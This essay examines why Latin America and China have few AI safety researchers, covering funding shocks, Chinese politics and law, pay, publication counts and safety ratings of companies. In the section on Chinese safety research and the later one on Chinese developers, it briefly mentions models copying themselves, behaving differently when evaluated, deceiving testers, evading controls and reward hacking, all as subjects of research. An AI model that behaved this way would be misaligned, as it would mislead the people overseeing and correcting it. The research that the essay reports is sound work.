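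By this account, funders were willing to pay for experiments until November 2022, and a new project in a country with no safety community counted as one. Organisers did not need to know much about AI. If a project failed, the funder at least learned whether the new place had talent. Several projects started this way.

Persuading people of the arguments was harder than getting funding. Organisers usually presented AI risk as one of several threats to future generations, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Some Brazilians disliked being asked to think about distant generations when so many people in their country were poor. The organiser sometimes made AI a smaller part of the programme, and found it easier to explain how a rare disaster could damage schools, hospitals and the economy, as COVID-19 had done.

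### What happened after November 2022

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was one of effective altruism's largest donors, collapsed in November 2022. Its money disappeared, and other grantmakers became slower and more cautious for a time. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*, a 2023 post, reported significant changes in the movement's funding that year, though it took many of its figures at face value.

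The Condor Camp organiser thought that experimental projects suffered most, and that projects in poorer countries usually counted as experimental. Many of these projects froze or closed. Some later received money, but by then their staff had taken other work or could not face more uncertainty. Young people in these countries often help to pay their family's bills and believe they will get few chances at a career. A six-month funding delay that a graduate in London might cover with savings could therefore end a project in Brazil.

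Other things changed while funding shrank. The movement was dealing with scandals over racism and sexual harassment, and some professors in Brazil, India and Mexico told students that AI safety resembled a doomsday cult. The organiser heard that Condor Camp participants had received such warnings. During the same months, the organiser wrote memos urging field-builders to slow down, for fear that poor work would damage the subject's reputation in new countries. Some projects may have stopped because their leaders accepted that argument or because students had lost interest, in which case more money would not have saved them.

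A few organisers continued through the winter, and the Condor Camp organiser praised some in India for using the time to study and plan. Their groups kept accurate information available while newspapers wrote mostly about billionaires. This is weak evidence that a committed group can survive a shortage of money, at least for a few months.

Attention recovered faster than funding. ChatGPT had made AI familiar to the public, and in March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems. Brazilian national news soon covered existential risk from AI. According to the organiser, people in places without a safety community became much more willing to consider extreme scenarios, and changing career became easier. Funders resumed making grants, but gave less than in 2022 and expected more from applicants.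 Condor Camp began to focus on AI.

### The groups that exist in 2026

By 2026 funders were giving far more to AI safety than in 2022, but the two best-known Latin American programmes had closed. The table lists the main groups that a Brazilian researcher identified in a survey of the region. The researcher used an AI model to help find them, so the survey may have missed some, and described its coverage of Mexico, Central America and the Caribbean as thin.

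| Group | Where | What it does or did | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condor Camp | Brazil | Sought out university students | Closed |
| AI Futures Fellowship | ITAM, a university in Mexico City | Trained fellows | Closed |
| Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub | Argentina | Runs courses, paper clubs and research projects | Active, with about 200 members |
| AI Safety Brazil | Brazil | Covers harms from bias to catastrophe | Active and small |
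| CEGIA | Brazil | Recruits people and contributes to policy debates | Active |
| Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales | Spain, working on Latin America | Researches global catastrophic risks in Spanish | Active |

The Buenos Aires hub is probably the largest. Eitan Sprejer and Luca De Leo co-founded it, and it draws mainly on the University of Buenos Aires. Members take courses run with BlueDot, meet weekly to reproduce recent safety papers in code, and can apply for a six-month scholarship with a mentor and a stipend. They have written papers on monitoring how AI models reason and on using debate between models to supervise them. Much of the work started in short online hackathons run by Apart Research, and some of it has co-authors abroad. Projects often end with the hackathon because no university in the region seems to have a permanent AI safety lab.

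Safety research also exists outside these groups. MiJaBench, a test built at the Federal University of Goiás in Brazil, uses English and Portuguese prompts to check whether a model refuses harmful requests about some minority groups more readily than about others. Brazilian researchers can do such work in an ordinary computer science department, with no connection to the safety network. The national science councils fund AI research in general but have no identifiable safety programme.

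The researcher estimated that Coefficient Giving has spent roughly $800,000, in a handful of grants, on building safety capacity in Latin America. The Centre for Effective Altruism, EA Funds and Manifund have also supported community programmes there. Coefficient's $800,000 is less than 0.2% of the $450 million it had spent on AI risk by early 2025, while the region has about 8% of the world's people. BlueDot's June 2025 grant alone was 32 times as large. These figures suggest that the growth in total funding since 2023 mostly went elsewhere.

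Nearly all the money that did arrive came from foreign donors with ties to effective altruism, which can make it harder to set up the permanent institutions the groups lack. According to the same researcher, local universities hesitate to host a programme that looks like part of an American movement. Larger grants from the same donors might increase that suspicion, while money from a Brazilian or Argentine science council would avoid it.

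### How much the Latin American case shows about money

The timing fits the funding explanation quite well. Projects started when grants were easy to get and stopped when grants became scarce, and their organisers named money as one of the reasons. They described a sequence in which a funder delayed, the organiser needed an income, and nobody was left to restart the project. These accounts are better evidence than a correlation between grants and staff.

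But the grants shrank in the same month as the movement's reputation suffered, so the timing cannot separate their effects. Nor does it show what would have happened to a project with secure funding throughout. It is also unclear why Condor Camp and the Mexican fellowship closed after safety funding had recovered worldwide. Little of that money may have reached Latin America, or their founders may have moved on to other work.

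The Buenos Aires hub suggests that money matters more for keeping researchers than for attracting people. Volunteers can run a reading group or a weekend hackathon for very little, and a couple of hundred people have joined. Keeping a researcher for five years takes a salary, and no institution in the region offers many. If a cut in grants closes posts but leaves reading groups running, most of the damage would be visible in the number of full-time staff rather than the number of members.

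Some of the people who benefit from the grants move abroad. The Condor Camp organiser knew of people from poorer countries who left for safety fellowships and then did capability research at AI companies. Others stayed in safety, and researchers from Brazil, Argentina and Peru now work on AI risk at institutions in Britain and the United States. The organiser wondered whether the most talented would have found international opportunities anyway. If so, the grants changed fewer careers than the success stories imply. A Chilean reader of the 2026 survey thought that most of the best opportunities were still in the United States, China, Britain or the European Union.

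All of this evidence comes from a few participants. Both main accounts are by Brazilians who work in the field, and the organiser called the first one rough and warned that it simplified a very varied group of countries. The accounts may also understate the losses, because people whose projects ended in early 2023 had less reason to write about them afterwards. Nobody seems to have compiled the start date, end date and funders of every project in the region, or compared those projects with ones that never depended on EA money.

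Coefficient Giving and the Long-Term Future Fund could test the explanation with records they presumably already have. They could count their Latin American applicants from 2022, separate those they funded before November from those they refused or delayed after it, and find out how many in each group still work on AI safety.

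## China: whether politics keeps researchers from discussing AI risk

The Latin American groups could accept money from any foreign donor. In China, the state decides which foreign organisations may operate and what charities may do, and it treats AI as a main source of economic growth.

The political explanation combines four claims that need separate evidence: the state censors discussion of severe AI risk; it restricts independent organisations and foreign money; visas, export controls and rivalry keep Chinese and Western researchers apart; and researchers who voice doubts about a national priority damage their careers.

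### Public warnings since 2021

The censorship claim is the easiest to test, because public warnings by people in China count directly against it. In 2021 Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen, two scientists on a committee that advises the government on AI strategy, published an article with colleagues about the risks of artificial general intelligence. They summarised approaches to alignment from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and cited other well-known Western works. They also wrote that the subject had attracted little attention in China and recommended following the international debate more closely. In the same year Huang and Zhang Hongjiang, who chaired the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a government-backed research centre, endorsed the Chinese translation of a book on alignment by Stuart Russell.

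The table lists some later statements and where people made them.

| Date | Who | Where | What they said or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, with other academics and executives | An American non-profit's website | Signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war |
| October 2023 | Prominent Chinese and Western scientists | Oxford | Signed a letter on "unacceptable risks to humanity" from uncontrolled AI development |
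| July 2024 | Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University | Shanghai | Warned that AI could eliminate humans |
| July 2024 | Communist Party leaders | Beijing | Adopted the goal of a system to supervise and regulate AI safety |
| February 2025 | China AI Safety and Development Association | Paris | Called for early-warning thresholds for AI that may pose existential risks |
| April 2025 | The Politburo, one of the Party's highest bodies | Beijing | Discussed "unprecedented risks" and plans for monitoring and emergency response |
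| July 2026 | Xi Jinping | Shanghai | Called for faster progress on safeguards against loss of control |

Most of this record comes from *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), which draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents. Statements made in China matter more than letters in English, which might be meant only for foreigners. Yao, the country's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, told an audience in Shanghai that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". He gives much the same message as a main convener of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western experts sign joint warnings. Xi has praised his scientific work in a public letter, so he does not seem to have lost his standing over the warnings.

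By 2026, AI risk was an almost routine subject in China. That July, Xi attended the World AI Conference, the Shanghai event where Yao had spoken, for the first time. Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, publishes a newsletter called *AI Safety in China*, the same title as Lao Mein's LessWrong post. Its September issues covered the Chinese AI regulator's warnings about loss of control and AI-enabled biological risks, and a third version of the official AI safety framework. Researchers in China can discuss severe AI risk in public.

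### A safety institute without staff

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) shows how the state has accommodated these concerns. After Britain and the United States announced their safety institutes in November 2023, several Chinese groups competed to become the Chinese equivalent. The winner, revealed in Paris, was a coalition that includes Tsinghua, BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and research bodies under the industry ministry.

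CnAISDA seems to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, whereas the British institute started with about £50 million a year and more than 100 people. Singer and colleagues conclude that CnAISDA's main function is to represent China abroad. Its website was only in English when they wrote, and they point out that "safety" comes before "development" in the English name but after it in the Chinese one. They suspect that the government backed the association largely to gain a place in international discussions.

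Even so, its members said more about catastrophic risk than some of their counterparts. France and India had announced their institutes a month earlier without discussing the possibility that advanced AI might be hard to control. Another survey of the same bodies, Elmgren and Guest's *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (2024), found relevant work at institutions that do not describe themselves as safety organisations. For example, the Shanghai AI Laboratory exists mainly to support Chinese industry, but its widely used platform for testing models includes safety tests.

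### What remains off limits

Chinese censors care a great deal about AI, but mostly about its output on politics. *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026), from the human rights organisation HRIC, describes technical standards that treat departures from the Party's narratives as a security risk. When HRIC's testers asked Kimi K3, a Chinese model, to evaluate Xi or explain what happened on 4 June 1989, it avoided answering.

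These limits probably leave Chinese researchers much less free to join governance, policy and advocacy work than technical projects. A researcher in Beijing can publish on whether a model deceives its testers, but could hardly publish on whether the Party can be trusted with a model that gives its owner decisive power. Nearly half of the network's listed staff work in governance, policy or advocacy, and many of them study who should control advanced AI and how the United States and China might compete for it.

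Some direct evidence of this caution comes from The Cognitive Revolution podcast's *Nathan Goes to China*, in which host Nathan Labenz reports on two weeks of conversations in China in July 2026. He asked a professor with many safety papers whether colleagues read *AI 2027*, a widely discussed American scenario about a race to superhuman AI. The professor said they did not, because it was "too political" and its account of US–China rivalry might scare people off. Labenz promised everyone he met anonymity, which should have made candour easier but means nobody can check the remark. Anthropic, which has a strong interest in AI policy, sponsored the podcast.

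Information about accidents is also sensitive. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* describes a list of software vulnerabilities that the developer Z.ai published and then removed. The company now says it will publish such findings through state databases. Chinese rules require firms to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. Colville notes that the same is true in the United States. Outside researchers may therefore be free to discuss loss of control in general but know little about what has gone wrong inside Chinese companies.

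### Independent organisations and foreign money

China has almost none of the small, donor-funded non-profits that make up much of the network. Labenz found that most safety work there happens in universities and some in companies, and he thought the non-profits he heard about mainly provided uncontroversial social services. In the US, someone with an unpopular idea can start a non-profit by persuading one wealthy donor, but in China they also need official approval.

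ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*, an article in a newsletter on Chinese technology, traces the difference partly to the Charity Law of 2016, which requires charities to register, disclose their finances and accept supervision, and places their work under the Party's leadership. The government welcomes private money for schools, health and poverty relief, but it does not want donors to set their own political agenda. China has 539 billionaires, and one or two of them could pay for a sizeable safety field, but none has done so. The article concludes that independent safety work in China has "basically no money" and that the main bottleneck is "not ideological but material".

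This conclusion is right that research posts are scarce, but the cause is partly political. If the law discourages a Chinese donor from founding an independent institute, the resulting lack of posts looks like an ordinary shortage of funds.

Another law, in force since January 2017, restricts foreign donors. To work in mainland China, a foreign foundation must either find an official Chinese sponsor and register an office with the public security authorities, or arrange temporary activities through an approved kind of Chinese partner. Chinese organisations and individuals may not take money from foreign non-governmental organisations that have done neither. An American funder that can pay a newcomer in Nairobi within days therefore could not pay a reading group in Wuhan the same way. The recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund who said that some Chinese projects can accept donations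 only from Chinese citizens was probably describing the effects of rules like these. The law leaves exchanges between foreign and Chinese universities largely to other regulations, so a joint paper with a professor at Tsinghua should be easier to arrange than a grant to an independent group.

Concordia AI, formerly Concordia Consulting, shows that an organisation can work within these constraints. It describes itself as a social enterprise. A Chinese business does not need to register as a foreign organisation, though a grant to it from a foreign foundation would presumably still fall under the 2017 law. Concordia organised the first lecture series on alignment in China, with speakers such as the American researcher Paul Christiano, and translated Western papers for it. It now hosts a safety forum at the World AI Conference, where the 2026 speakers included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

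Concordia also publishes findings unfavourable to Chinese companies. Its risk monitor rates 47 leading models, in Chinese and English, on capabilities and safety. Labenz reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models do best on safety and Chinese models generally do worse. The website has stayed online, though it would be an obvious target if the authorities wanted to suppress criticism of Chinese AI safety. But this does not show that the authorities would tolerate ten such organisations, or that Concordia could campaign against a government policy.

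Universities offer a safer route. In July 2026 Tsinghua's College of AI opened an AI safety hub, and Labenz attended the launch. Speakers cited Constellation in Berkeley and LISA in London, two shared workplaces for safety researchers, as models. They plan to send students abroad and host foreign residents, and a European professor on the founding board is moving to Beijing. Labenz found no coverage of the event in English, so foreigners counting safety organisations could easily miss the hub.

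Restrictions on organisations are the best-supported part of the political explanation. They explain why Chinese researchers can publish safety papers and still be absent from a network of non-profits. But Japan and Germany also have few of the network's institutions, despite having no comparable restrictions, so China might have few independent safety groups even if its laws were less restrictive.

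### How much safety research China produces

Concordia's reports are more useful than the ETO Research Almanac for measuring work on severe risks, because they count papers on "frontier" AI safety, meaning the safety of the most advanced systems. Concordia's spring 2024 report, *The State of AI Safety in China*, counted nearly 15 technical papers a month over the previous six months and identified 11 key research groups. ETO's broader count for China averages about 94 safety papers a month between 2019 and 2024. Frontier work was therefore a small part of Chinese safety research. Its share in early 2024 was probably less than a sixth, because total output had risen above the six-year average by then.

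Concordia released its 2026 report on 14 July, with a searchable database of papers. According to the Cognitive Revolution, the database shows 50 to 60 Chinese frontier safety papers a month by mid-2026, up from a couple a month in 2023. If Concordia's criteria stayed the same, output has grown nearly fourfold since early 2024. Labenz guesses that the English-speaking countries produce 50 to a few hundred frontier safety papers a month. That range is too wide to measure China's lag, but it makes a hundredfold gap very unlikely.

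Many of the papers address the same dangers as work in Berkeley and London. The 2024 report covers research on misuse in biology and chemistry and on tests for "power-seeking" in language models. Chinese researchers claimed in December 2024 that advanced AI systems had already crossed a "red line" by copying themselves. A 2025 paper examined whether models behave differently when they are being evaluated, and another introduced a set of tests for deception. A paper whose last author was Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, cited the Western research agenda Guaranteed Safe AI in its opening paragraph.

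Chinese safety researchers seem to talk about their work differently from Western ones. Labenz heard about reliability, the protection of children and above all agents, AI systems that act without step-by-step instructions, but little about unlikely catastrophes. The professor who avoided *AI 2027* was surprised to learn that Americans discuss their estimates of the probability of doom over lunch. Labenz thinks the difference arises because Chinese safety researchers are mostly professors who rose through ordinary academic posts, while the Western field grew from outsiders with unusual ideas. If he is right, a Chinese researcher may work on the same problems as the safety network for years without seeing herself as part of it.

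Official work is even more cautious. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a 90-page report on agent safety from a national standards committee. The report concentrates on near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised tool use, but it also proposes limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which suggests some concern about losing control.

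### Contact between Chinese and Western researchers

Individual researchers in China and the West have kept in touch. Between 2022 and the spring of 2024, China and Western countries held eight unofficial or semi-official dialogues on AI, two of them about the safety and governance of the most advanced systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia as a contributor, alongside researchers from Oxford, Berkeley and the London safety organisation Apollo Research. Zeng Yi served on the advisory panel for the previous edition.

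Chinese researchers probably know the safety network's work much better than its members know Chinese work. Executives at a large Chinese technology company told Labenz that they use an AI agent to read American safety discussions and write a daily digest. He knew of little comparable effort to follow Chinese discussions.

Many of the barriers come from the American side. The Commerce Department has put BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to listed foreign organisations. BAAI belongs to CnAISDA and hosts one of China's main AI conferences, where foreign safety researchers have spoken. Members of Congress have also proposed restrictions on AI research with China. Singer and colleagues expect such measures to discourage American institutions from working with CnAISDA. Other countries have been more open, and Singapore has worked with BAAI on red-teaming (deliberately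 attacking a system to find its weaknesses). However, DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) points out that governments initially left China out of the international network of safety institutes.

The effect of visas is harder to measure. A 2020 proclamation by President Trump denied entry to some Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that support the Chinese military. It did not single out AI safety, and there seems to be no published count of safety researchers who lost a place, missed a conference or decided not to apply. Visa refusals would also affect capability researchers, many of whom still reached American universities and companies, so travel restrictions alone would poorly explain the absence of Chinese safety researchers.

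Relations between the governments have been worse than relations between scientists. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, someone who worked on the issue for the Biden administration says China first gave proposals for AI talks "essentially a cold shoulder", partly because of American export controls on advanced chips. The two sides met in Geneva in May 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment, those talks failed because the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent diplomats who wanted the export controls lifted.

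A two-year freeze followed. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reported that both presidents had agreed to set up an official dialogue. They confirmed the plan when Xi visited Washington in September, and the American government also announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Washington called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing called them a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The speakers on Trivium China's podcast *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, recorded a few days after the visit, expected the first meeting in November but said it was unclear what the dialogue would involve.

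Such talks might reassure a Chinese professor that contact with American safety researchers is acceptable. But they do not pay for conference visits, remove BAAI from the Entity List or create jobs, so they would change the network's membership slowly, if at all.

### Doubts about a national priority

Chinese leaders have tied AI closely to economic growth and self-sufficiency, especially since the company DeepSeek released a highly capable model in January 2025. DeepSeek's chief executive met Xi and Premier Li Qiang within weeks. A researcher who argued that such companies should slow down would be opposing a central policy as well as a powerful industry.

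In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower development of frontier AI, and the response in China showed the political limits on discussing AI risk there. State media rejected the idea. Trivium China reports that *China Daily* called it a "self-serving bid for profit". The nationalist newspaper *Global Times* saw a "hidden agenda" against Chinese AI, according to Vesti.bg's *Двойният страх на Китай от изкуствения интелект* (2026) ("China's double fear of artificial intelligence"). Vesti.bg also describes an article in which Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, put the security of the regime first among six AI risks. Kendra Schaefer, an analyst at Trivium China, thinks China takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem.

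This distinction matters for the network, where many people support slowing or pausing AI development. Zhou Bowen has offered Chinese researchers a more acceptable idea, the "45-degree line", which holds that safety and capability should improve at the same rate. Researchers can use it to ask for more safety work without asking anyone to build less. A Chinese branch of PauseAI is hard to imagine. Some people in China reportedly see AI safety as a Western trick to hold the country back, though Labenz met nobody who said so.

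The Chinese government is willing to slow companies down for its own reasons. In 2023 it kept Chinese firms from launching chatbots for about six months while it wrote rules, mainly about politically sensitive content. The danger for researchers therefore comes from calling for a delay independently, or from seeming to repeat an American demand.

### Formulas, belief and silence

Sceptics object that official statements are weak evidence of what anyone believes. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Party's goals seriously constrain Chinese companies and scientists, and that the state's idea of safety is unsafe by the standards of freer societies. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so an official who promises "safe" AI may have censorship in mind. McGuire predicted in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing would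 not negotiate on AI safety in good faith.

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of artificial general intelligence but gave it medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers and found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Only nine had results published by launch. Companies may have run tests privately, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers. The official safety framework mentions models that deceive evaluators and evade controls, but SemiAnalysis found that it imposes no capability-based duties on companies.

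These points are strong evidence about how far China will regulate AI, but weaker evidence about whether researchers may discuss its risks. When Xi talks about keeping AI under human control, a professor in Hangzhou can quote him in a grant application, and the quotation can protect the professor even if Xi doesn't mean it. That protection may cover only work that keeps to the official language, which a paper on controlling AI agents fits better than an essay on whether anybody should build them.

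Self-censorship is harder to rule out because it leaves no trace. The people in the table are a poor sample for detecting it. Yao and Zeng have high positions and international reputations, and Fu Ying, who announced CnAISDA to the world, is a former vice minister of foreign affairs. A doctoral student without such protection might say nothing. The growth in papers is somewhat better evidence, since publishing dozens a month requires many junior authors willing to put their names to work on deception or loss of control. But those authors may still keep their opinions on pausing AI to themselves.

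Researchers could measure self-censorship by giving the same anonymous survey to Chinese AI researchers in Beijing, Singapore and California, with questions about both technical risks and slowing down AI development. If public self-censorship were the only difference, the three groups would give similar private answers but write about different subjects. Comparing their publications would then show which subjects people avoid when they live in China.

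## China: pay and prestige in safety work and capability work

If researchers in China can publish papers on loss of control, something other than censorship may keep them from making a career of it. Lao Mein, a Chinese LessWrong writer who had worked only in small companies, argued in two posts in spring 2023 that the main obstacle was the lack of well-paid jobs.

### Lao Mein's argument

The first post, *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, appeared in April. In it, Lao Mein wrote that Chinese members of EA had spent more than five years trying to build a field without success. In China's forums on EA and AI safety, he found mostly expatriates and people living abroad, who usually wrote in English and repeated or translated Western ideas. He knew of only one group doing technical alignment work, and its founder was paying for everything himself because he could not work out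 how to get Western non-profit funding. Lao Mein guessed that Chinese EA members had not funded the founder because each side was waiting for the other to make contact.

The engineers he worked with usually found AI risk interesting, said they might change jobs if a company working on it paid a lot, and went back to their tasks. Appeals to altruism put people off. He called the concept of EA "foreign and repulsive to the Chinese mindset" and wrote that people in China see volunteering for a local charity or giving to one as naive. Many of them remembered living on much lower salaries a few years earlier and saw no reason to give their earnings to strangers.

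In the second post, *AI Safety in China*, Lao Mein proposed paying researchers in China more than the market rate for technical work, possibly on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), and letting them tell their friends. He thought high pay would give the field status, draw in more researchers and eventually influence the experts whom Chinese officials consult. He expected the government to ignore such a project. He also objected to what he saw as a purity test in EA, a preference for safety recruits who will never do capability work. Passing it means permanently giving up the best-paid jobs in AI, an idea he said Chinese researchers found repugnant.

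Lao Mein guessed from personal impression that 10 to 20 people had safety jobs in China, most of them expatriates and EA members, and that fewer than 10 did technical alignment work. A year later, Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* listed 11 research groups, so the guess probably left out professors and students who studied safety in ordinary university departments.

### What the replies disputed

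One reader complained that the first post gave almost no evidence and asked for links to Chinese newspapers. Another, who had left China in 2015, knew many young Chinese people who cared about equality and altruism. This reader had given an interview about AI safety to the Chinese magazine Sanlian Lifeweek. It got more than 100,000 views on WeChat and only positive comments, and a few people then got in touch about EA or AI safety. Views and positive comments don't show that anyone would change careers, but this was the only evidence in the discussion from outside the writers' own circles.

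Someone who knew the Chinese EA community said that its field-building team had only about ten people and lacked money and especially talent. If so, the absence of a field after five years is weak evidence about what a larger effort could have done.

Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction brought many Western readers to his ideas, but Lao Mein begged people never to translate it into Chinese because readers there would find it embarrassing. A reader replied that a translation already existed and had fairly good reviews. Nobody in the discussion had survey data on how Chinese engineers see EA, so the evidence for its poor reputation is the testimony of a few people who knew different parts of China.

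The reader who blamed the language barrier thought Chinese audiences would be about as receptive as Western ones once somebody presented the arguments competently. Lao Mein's coworkers are weak evidence against this, since they had heard the argument from a colleague, presumably in Chinese, and still did nothing. But most Chinese engineers had probably never heard it, and language could explain that.

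Another reader replied that Western engineers act on the same motives that Chinese engineers state openly, which is a problem for the incentive explanation. An American may persuade himself that AI is harmless before taking a lucrative job, while Lao Mein's coworker accepts the risk and says what it would cost to hire him. If engineers in both countries want money equally, the difference between the countries must come from the jobs available.

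### What capability work pays in China

Lao Mein guessed that the best Chinese machine-learning graduates started on more than $100,000 a year, that other graduates good enough to be hired in the West could be hired for about $30,000, and that star researchers earned between 50% and 100% of the American level. Pay at the top now looks much higher than he thought. Yicai Global's *AI PhD Holders From China’s Top Universities Enjoy Pay Boom* (2026) quotes an AI startup founder as saying that graduates of the top laboratories at Peking and Tsinghua universities can earn several million yuan a year at large technology companies, including shares and options.

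UDN's *清北AI博士年薪衝數百萬人民幣* ("Annual pay for Tsinghua and Peking AI PhDs reaches millions of yuan") gives the founder's reasoning. Alibaba's Qwen project has several hundred thousand AI chips, an investment of nearly $10 billion. A graduate who helps the company use 1% more of that capacity adds roughly $100 million in value, more than 200 times a salary of 3 million yuan ($445,000). A safety researcher's value is harder to calculate, because nobody can observe the accidents that the researcher prevented.

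Packages of that size are rare. In Ginger River Review's *What China's AI Talent Market Is Paying For*, the recruiter Max Xiao says that some new PhDs get 3 million yuan, mostly not in cash, but that the great majority earn 300,000 to 500,000 yuan ($45,000 to $74,000) in cash. Du (2026), in *AI talent demand surges as top algorithm roles earn 27,000 yuan*, reports that starting pay for the top algorithm roles was about 27,000 yuan a month in a survey of 6,352 companies by the recruitment platform 51job. That is 324,000 yuan a year, near the bottom of Xiao's range. The survey covers many kinds of employer, while Xiao recruits for AI companies, so his range may be closer to what a safety employer would have to match.

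Ten researchers would cost about $740,000 a year at the top of Xiao's ordinary range, or $4.45 million at 3 million yuan each. Both sums are small compared with BlueDot's June 2025 grant, so a large donor could afford Lao Mein's plan, although China's law on foreign organisations would complicate the payments. But ordinary pay would probably not give the field the status Lao Mein wanted, because students talk about the exceptional offers.

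Not all graduates take the best-paid jobs. China Newsweek's *等不及毕业了！年薪600万抢人* (2026) ("Can't wait for graduation! Companies offer 6 million yuan a year") lists where 14 graduates of a Tsinghua laboratory for language AI went that summer. Four joined ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, three joined companies that grew out of the laboratory, one joined DeepSeek, and six stayed in research at universities or other institutions. Some of the six may have had no industry offer. But if this laboratory is at all typical, a good share of the strongest graduates still choose research posts, where most Chinese safety work takes place.

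Chinese papers on severe AI risks also multiplied before companies created well-paid safety careers. Lao Mein had expected that China would still have no safety field after five more years unless tactics changed. Researchers evidently did not need above-market salaries to take up the subject. However, the professors among them already had paid posts, and their students may have written safety papers to help them get ordinary industry jobs.

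### Safety jobs at Chinese developers

In 2023 a reader of Lao Mein's second post suggested creating alignment departments inside existing technology companies. Lao Mein liked the idea and thought AI safety would remain "a cool but easily forgotten idea" until people could make a career of it.

In October 2026, ByteDance's AI research unit, Seed, set up an alignment and preparedness team and began looking for 10 researchers worldwide, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026). Lianhe Zaobao's *字节跳动设立AI安全与对齐部门 防范AI代理风险* ("ByteDance sets up AI safety and alignment department to guard against risks from AI agents") reports that Chinese developers had mostly handled safety as part of general corporate compliance, and that Seed is said to be the first leading Chinese AI laboratory with a separate safety department. The department will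 test models, train them to follow human intentions and guard against their use in making biological or nuclear weapons.

The arrangements address prestige as well as pay. The department's head reports directly to the head of Seed, which has also promised the department computing power comparable to what the teams building its most advanced models receive, according to The News International's *China’s ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive*. Computing power affects status because researchers need it to run the experiments that build their reputations. Seed's staff reportedly regard safety as a core capability that decides whether companies can use AI agents on a large scale. If that view spreads, managers will be able to estimate the commercial value of safety work, much as they do for work on chip efficiency.

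Ten safety posts are few for a company of ByteDance's size. Its Top Seed scheme planned to hire about 30 outstanding PhD graduates in 2026 to work on large language models and related systems, and early that year Seed had nearly 100 openings in the United States alone, according to The Straits Times' *TikTok owner ByteDance hiring for AI team in US*. The salaries for the ten safety posts do not seem to be public, so it is unclear whether they match the Top Seed offers.

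The department also takes over Seed's existing responsible-AI team and some of its chat-model staff. So ByteDance already employed people to work on safety in the broad sense, but the 2025 list of the network's staff had no Chinese company team on its technical side. Other Chinese developers probably have similar employees, whatever their job titles. Concordia's newsletter *AI Safety in China* has recently covered DeepSeek's work against reward hacking (when a model earns its training reward without doing the intended task), the staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 model and limits on the use of the Kimi model in cyberattacks, all of which require staff.

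Such jobs may not lead into AI safety networks. An engineer who stops a chatbot from helping hackers learns useful skills, but her employer has little reason to send her to a workshop in Berkeley on the risk of losing control of AI. In May 2026 the same newsletter reported that safeguards against misuse were improving in leading models while protection against loss of control had stagnated. It monitors both Chinese and foreign models, so companies in several countries may be investing mainly in the kinds of safety that customers and regulators notice.

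### How outsiders rate Chinese developers

Published safety policies and outside assessments give some indication of how seriously companies take safety work. The number of companies worldwide with a frontier safety framework, a plan for testing for severe risks and responding to them, more than doubled in 2025 to at least 12, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Several Chinese companies had promised such steps at a 2024 summit in Seoul. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found in October 2025 that none of them had kept the promise, though compliance elsewhere was also patchy. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory had published its own framework with Concordia.

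The most detailed comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Seven reviewers, including Zeng Yi in Beijing, graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The table compares the companies' overall grades with those in the previous edition, *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

| Company | Main base | December 2025 | July 2026 | Full safety framework | Answered the 2026 survey |
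|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | United States | C+ | C | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | United Kingdom | C | C | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | United States | D | D+ | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | China | D | D- | No | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | D- | No | No |
| xAI | United States | D | F | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | China | D | F | No | No |
| Mistral | France | – | F | No | No |

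The companies that answered the institute's survey took the top five places, so some of the low grades may reflect a failure to answer as well as poor practice. Z.ai answered and still came well below Meta. The reviewers credited it with building some safety research into its products and having procedures for responding to incidents. They attributed the Chinese companies' grades more to Chinese regulation than to the companies' own initiative, and called leaving the prevention of extreme risks entirely to the government "complete passivity". The institute has campaigned for a pause in AI development, so it probably judges companies by stricter standards than most governments would.

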